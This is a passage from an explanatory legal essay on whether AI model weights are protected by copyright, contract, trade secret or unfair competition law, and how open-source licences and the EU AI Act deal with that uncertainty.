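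Some recipients contested Meta's notices, and Henderson and Lemley report that Meta eventually gave up as the model spread. Under the Act, a website that receives a valid counter-notice generally restores the material within about two weeks unless the claimant sues. To keep the material down, Meta would have had to ask a court to recognise its copyright in the weights. The timing was awkward because Meta was resisting other people's copyright claims over AI, as Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* noted. A developer without a copyright should not use this procedure, because it does not cover breaches of contract and someone who knowingly makes a false claim of infringement can be liable for damages.

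By late 2024 Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term. They thought Stable Diffusion offered perfect test cases, because people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent, and almost all of its licences prohibited this. The San Francisco City Attorney sued websites that offered such images, but the model's developers did not. Developers of closed models can act without a court by cutting off access. OpenAI banned the developer who used its model to build a chatbot imitating Dean Phillips, a candidate for the 2024 Democratic presidential nomination, but a developer cannot withdraw access to weights that people have already downloaded.

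Meta has continued to send legal notices. In 2026, the Heretic Free Software Project removed its modified versions of Llama after receiving one, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. This shows that a licence can influence people who would rather avoid a dispute, but it did not test whether Meta's terms are enforceable.

### Trade secrets

Unlike contract law, trade secret law can bind people who have no agreement with the developer. If someone breaks into a developer's servers and steals unpublished weights, the developer can sue the thief and anyone who acquires the weights knowing they were stolen. The developer does not have to prove authorship or originality, but it must show that the weights are valuable because they are secret and that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret.

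A cannot meet that test, because it put the weights online for everyone. The LLaMA leak is a closer case, since Meta first gave the weights only to people it had approved. Meta might have had a claim against whoever leaked the weights. But once thousands of strangers can download a file, its contents are no longer secret, so a claim against later users becomes very weak.

Even a secret that stays on the developer's servers has limited protection. State and federal trade secret law both allow reverse engineering, or working out how a product functions by examining it. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2024 experiment in which researchers recovered the exact values of some layers of a closed model by sending it queries. A developer can forbid this in its terms of service, but courts disagree about whether such bans are enforceable. In *Vault v. Quaid* (1988), the Fifth Circuit refused to apply a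 state law that supported a ban on taking software apart, but the Federal Circuit upheld a contractual ban on reverse engineering in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003).

### Distillation

Competitors can also benefit from a closed model without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It called this a "violation of our terms of service and regional access restrictions" (Fortune, 2026). In June, it made a similar accusation against operators linked to Alibaba (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top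 Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Copyright gives the developers little help here. The terms Henderson and Lemley reviewed in 2024 assigned any rights in the outputs to the user, and the outputs probably have no copyright. Developers must therefore rely on contract, which raises all the problems of a ban on competition. In the Reddit case, Anthropic argued that contract claims over scraping were really copyright claims. Had that argument succeeded, defendants could have used it against Anthropic's own terms.

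The allegation of fraudulent accounts gives Anthropic a stronger position than X had. In a later order in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that X's claims about access failed partly because the data was public, so Bright Data did not need to invent accounts or misrepresent itself. If the Chinese companies did both, Anthropic could base a claim on deception rather than copying. Federal trade secret law also lists misrepresentation among the improper means of acquiring a secret, though Anthropic would still have to identify something secret in the answers it gives customers.

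Proving the case would be difficult. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that a developer must show who acted, through which account and with what measurable harm, when the queries may come from many accounts and intermediaries. Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, says that much of the conduct happens outside the United States and would be "very challenging" to address in a US court. Some in China also reject the premise that distillation is wrong. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says in Chen and Zhang's (2026) *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that the whole industry uses the technique.

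### Unfair competition

The Beijing court protected Douyin's selfie model under Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, which did not require a contract between Douyin and Yiruike. It held that the model's structure and parameters "constitute competitive interests", as quoted in China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025). China IP Law Update reports that the court relied on Douyin's investment, the income the model had earned, and Yiruike's breach of recognised business ethics in using it. A Chinese developer can therefore have a claim against someone who takes its weights, even without a copyright or a contract with them.

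US developers cannot count on unfair competition law in the same way. Courts have held that federal law displaces unfair competition claims that are really about copying, although Reddit's claim survived because Reddit also alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical safeguards. Even under the Chinese approach, A would have trouble suing C. Yiruike took a rival's model without permission and used it in a competing app, whereas C took weights that A had invited the public to download, and the two might not be competitors if A doesn't sell medical advice.

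## How the Open Source Initiative and licence writers have responded

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that approves open-source software licences, began writing a definition of open-source AI before anyone knew whether weights could be licensed. It published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024. An AI system qualifies if anyone may use, study, modify and share it, and if the developer supplies what people need to modify it.

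### How the OSI worded its definition

In spring 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) circulated draft 0.0.7 of its Open Source AI Definition. The accompanying table of required components asked for code under an "OSI-compliant license", but for weights only under "terms compatible with Open Source principles". The announcement, *Draft v.0.0.7 of the Open Source AI Definition*, listed the vague wording as a known issue. The OSI wanted lawyers' advice on whether to write a checklist for documents used to distribute weights, rely on its existing definition for software, or do something else.

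A lawyer replied in the same thread that copyright could not protect weights, because they are mathematical calculations, and that confidentiality would end once a developer published them. Copyright licences on public weights would then be unenforceable, including their attribution duties, warranty disclaimers and copyleft terms. The lawyer proposed binding recipients by contract, but conceded that a suitable contract for open source would be hard to structure. Contracts fit badly because open-source projects want people to pass copies on without collecting signatures. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* summarised the lawyer's comment in a weekly update on 22 April.

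Version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition requires "OSI-approved licenses" for code and "OSI-approved terms" for weights. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, the OSI chose "terms" because it does not yet know what legal mechanism will keep weights free. The OSI takes no stance on whether weights are copyrightable. A release candidate of *The Open Source AI Definition* says that weights "may be free by their nature", or that a licence or another legal instrument may be necessary. In either case, the developer must state explicitly that the weights are freely available to all.

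That statement can be useful even if nobody owns the weights, because a downloader cannot tell from the file whether the developer agrees that nobody does. When a model comes with no licence, a cautious company has to guess what the developer would do. A developer who has given permission in writing would have trouble suing people who relied on it.

The OSI judges the terms a developer writes, whether or not a court would enforce them. This seems right, since most users would rather comply with a licence than test it in court. OSI volunteers found that BLOOM, whose developers helped create the RAIL licences, would probably qualify as open source if its legal terms changed.

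In *Open Source When We Say So*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell objects to the words "OSI-approved". Mitchell points out that software used to count as open source if its licence met the definition, even without the OSI's approval. The OSI had turned down acceptable licences because they duplicated existing ones. Under the new wording, a model released under a new licence that lets anyone do anything is not open-source AI until the OSI approves the licence. The objection matters more for weights than for code, because good software licences have existed for decades while lawyers are still experimenting with terms for weights. The wording is also awkward for a developer who believes its weights are free by nature and has only a one-line statement to submit for approval.

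Carlo Piana stepped down as chair of the OSI's board on the day it announced its definition of open source AI. In *The Open Source AI Definition*, Piana (2024) counts nine and a half of the ten rules in the OSI's software definition as concerning licensing, and the remaining half as concerning source code. He asks what intellectual property right controls weights, and tells open-source lawyers that "Licenses are not central any more".

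The OSAID's requirements partly support him. A developer must also supply the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The lack of copyright in weights doesn't give anyone access to that material. But the training code still needs a licence, so Piana's remark applies better to weights than to whole AI systems. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), published in November, reports on the first of a series of public discussions about the definition's future.

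### What each kind of licence loses

Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 already give away nearly everything that copyright would let a developer withhold, so people who download weights under them can copy, change and sell the weights whether or not a copyright exists. If none exists, the developer can't require people who share the weights to give credit or include a copy of the licence. Apache 2.0 also grants patent rights and withdraws them from anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent. Those terms still work if the developer holds a relevant patent, because patents do not depend on copyright.

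The lawyer in the OSI's forum also counted the warranty disclaimer as a loss, but the loss is probably small. Implied warranties usually come from a contract, so someone who has no contract with the developer generally has no warranty to enforce. That person might still sue for negligence, and an "as is" notice may then protect the developer less than an agreed exclusion would. Even an agreed exclusion cannot cover gross negligence in civil law countries, as Benhamou (2024) notes in *Open Source AI*.

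Copyleft licences lose much more if weights aren't copyrightable. Suppose a developer publishes weights under a copyleft licence, and a company fine-tunes them and ships the result in a product under closed terms. If the weights are protected by copyright, the company may distribute its version only under the original licence. Otherwise, it needs no permission, and the developer can demand nothing unless the company agreed to a contract.

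The company's own weights would be just as unprotected, so anyone who extracted them from the product could copy them. Nobody could use copyright to close off a modified version, which is part of what copyleft is meant to achieve. But copyleft also requires people to share materials such as source code, and without that requirement the company could encrypt its weights and keep its training code secret.

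The French consultancy inno3 has proposed two ways to preserve copyleft. One, set out in *Open Source and AI*, is to treat weights as a database and release them under the Open Database License, which OpenStreetMap adopted after a licence designed for creative content proved a poor fit for map data. The Open Database License requires anyone who shares a modified database to use the same terms, and fine-tuned weights could count as a modified database. The proposal doesn't rely on copyright, but it does require the EU database right to cover weights, which is uncertain, and inno3 acknowledges that this right exists only in Europe.

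The other proposal relies on the copyright in the software around a model. inno3's *An “AI Model Component” Note for Open Source Licenses* offers a statement that programmers can attach to a copyleft program, declaring that a model built into the program is part of it. Anyone who distributes the program must then also supply the weights, the training code and a description of the training data. This requirement applies even if weights have no copyright, because the distributor still needs permission to copy the program.

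The statement only records how the programmer reads the existing licence, and inno3 admits that a judge could read it differently. inno3 compares the statement to a note in the Linux kernel, which says that ordinary programs running on Linux are not derivative works. Companies have relied on that note for about thirty years, though no court has ruled on it. Even if a court accepted inno3's reading, someone who took the weights without the program would have no obligations under the licence.

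Copyleft licences written specifically for models have made little progress at the OSI. Moming Duan, who submitted the ModelGo family of model licences for approval, told reviewers in December 2025 that he intended to withdraw the copyleft version because he could not identify a clear gap for it to fill (Duan (2025), in *[2nd Resubmission] ModelGo Attribution License, Version 2.0*). A reviewer had also raised concerns about the "preferred form", the material that a copyleft licensee would have to share so that others could make changes.

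### How new licences handle the doubt

Developers publish weights worldwide, but rights in them may differ from country to country. A French developer might hold a database right, and a British one might count as the author of a computer-generated work. If either posted weights without a licence, believing that nobody owns them, a company that copied them in Europe would be taking a risk. An express grant removes the risk from that developer's rights, and does no harm if the developer has none.

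The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, first dealt with weights in its Model Openness Framework, which grades releases on three levels according to which of 17 components the developer publishes. Guidance based on the framework from LF AI & Data, the foundation's AI arm, treats weights as data and recommends open data licences such as CDLA-Permissive-2.0 and CC-BY-4.0. CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence, covers the database right as well as copyright. It does not restrict uses that need no permission, so if neither right exists in the weights, the licence does not require users to give attribution.

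In 2025 the foundation released OpenMDW, a single permissive licence for everything in a model release. Michael Dolan, a lawyer at the foundation, submitted version 1.1 to the OSI in August 2026. *For Approval* (Chestek, 2026), a thread on the OSI's licence-review mailing list, reproduces his submission and the full licence text. Dolan explains that researchers had struggled to choose a separate licence for each part of a release. He lists 19 NVIDIA models among those already released under version 1.1.

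OpenMDW lets people "deal in the Model Materials without restriction", and this permission covers any copyright, patent, database right or trade secret in them. John Colagioia, a newcomer to the mailing list, asked what the licence could grant if models have no copyright. The lawyer Pamela Chestek answered that a release usually contains other works that are copyrighted, and that database rights may apply to the model. She wrote that nobody yet knows which area of law, if any, protects models, but she did not think this was a reason to dismiss the licence.

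Her answer is convincing for the grant, which works whatever rights exist. The clauses that bind users are less secure:

- A user accepts OpenMDW by "exercising rights granted to you under this agreement". Someone who copies only the weights, in a country where nobody owns them, arguably exercises no such right and so accepts nothing.
- Version 1.1 ends the permission of anyone who starts a lawsuit claiming that the materials infringe a patent or copyright. A publisher that sued over its articles would lose its rights in the code and any patents, but it could carry on using unprotected weights.

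Neither weakness costs the Linux Foundation much, because OpenMDW asks users to do little beyond keeping the licence text and notices.

Chestek objected to a clause that makes users "solely responsible" for clearing other people's rights in the materials. If a court read the clause as a duty, a developer could terminate the licence of any user who had not cleared the rights in all the training material, a task Chestek considers impossible. For weights alone, the strength of that threat depends on what rights the developer has in them.

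Other drafters also avoid asserting copyright in weights. Wind River's *The Model License* permits everything that "would otherwise infringe" the licensor's intellectual property rights, so it covers whatever rights the licensor has. China's OpenAtom Foundation made weights the main subject of its model licence because it thought copyright-based grants were often inadequate for weights.

The OSI's distinction between licences and terms has had little effect on this review. The lawyer Richard Fontana wrote that he might view a licence for weights alone differently, but that people could also use OpenMDW for ordinary software. Dolan (2026), in *For Approval*, agreed and did not ask for a looser standard. Smith (2026), in *For Approval*, wrote that the OSI tests AI licences against both its software definition and the OSAID.

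RAIL licences would be weakened more if weights were not copyrightable, because they are meant to control what users do. Benhamou and Reymond (2025), in *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0*, describe the aim as preventing misuse such as discrimination or defamation, and conclude that the restrictions are incompatible with the OSAID. CreativeML Open RAIL-M, the 2022 licence for the first Stable Diffusion models, first grants a copyright licence to the model and its derivatives. It then requires anyone who redistributes the model to include the same use restrictions in their own agreement with the next user.

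The licence writers based the permission on copyright and relied on a chain of agreements to pass on the restrictions. Without copyright, that chain ends when someone shares the weights without the terms.

A newer responsible-use licence has the same problem. The National University of Singapore's *ModelGo Attribution-ResponsibleAI License 2.0 (MG-BY-RAI-2.0)* (2025) grants rights only to users who accept its terms, and it treats exercising those rights as acceptance. Someone who can lawfully use the weights without those rights doesn't need to accept the terms.

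### The open-source exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives developers a reason to attach a licence even if they doubt that they own anything. Article 53(2) exempts providers of general-purpose AI models from some documentation duties if they publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on its use, and release it under a free and open-source licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" cannot use the exemption, and Benhamou adds that charging for a model can also rule it out.

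The Act does not identify which right in the weights the developer is supposed to license. Its recital 102 accepts licences that require users to give credit or to release modified versions under the same terms, and such conditions normally depend on copyright. inno3 complains that the Act never defines a free and open-source licence, and that existing definitions do not fit models. In September 2025, *Practical Tools for Facilitating Openness in AI R&D*, a talk by a Linux Foundation researcher (Osborne, 2025), still listed which licences comply as an open problem.

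The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 help to classify existing licences. Under them, a licence does not count as open source if it limits use to research or non-commercial purposes, or if it restricts companies above a certain number of users, as Llama's does. The guidelines do not settle whether anyone owns copyright in the weights.

A developer might publish weights with a note that nobody owns them and anyone may use them. If the note is correct, users are at least as free as under any licence. But the developer has not released the model "under a licence" in the ordinary sense, so a strict regulator could refuse the exemption. The exemption's purpose supports granting it, since the Act rewards developers for making models available. A cautious developer can avoid the argument by adding Apache 2.0 or OpenMDW, and loses nothing by doing so if it has no rights to give away.

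A developer with a restrictive licence might make the opposite argument, that its model should qualify because the restrictions are unenforceable without copyright, which leaves users free in practice. It would then have to concede to the regulator that its own licence terms do not bind anyone.
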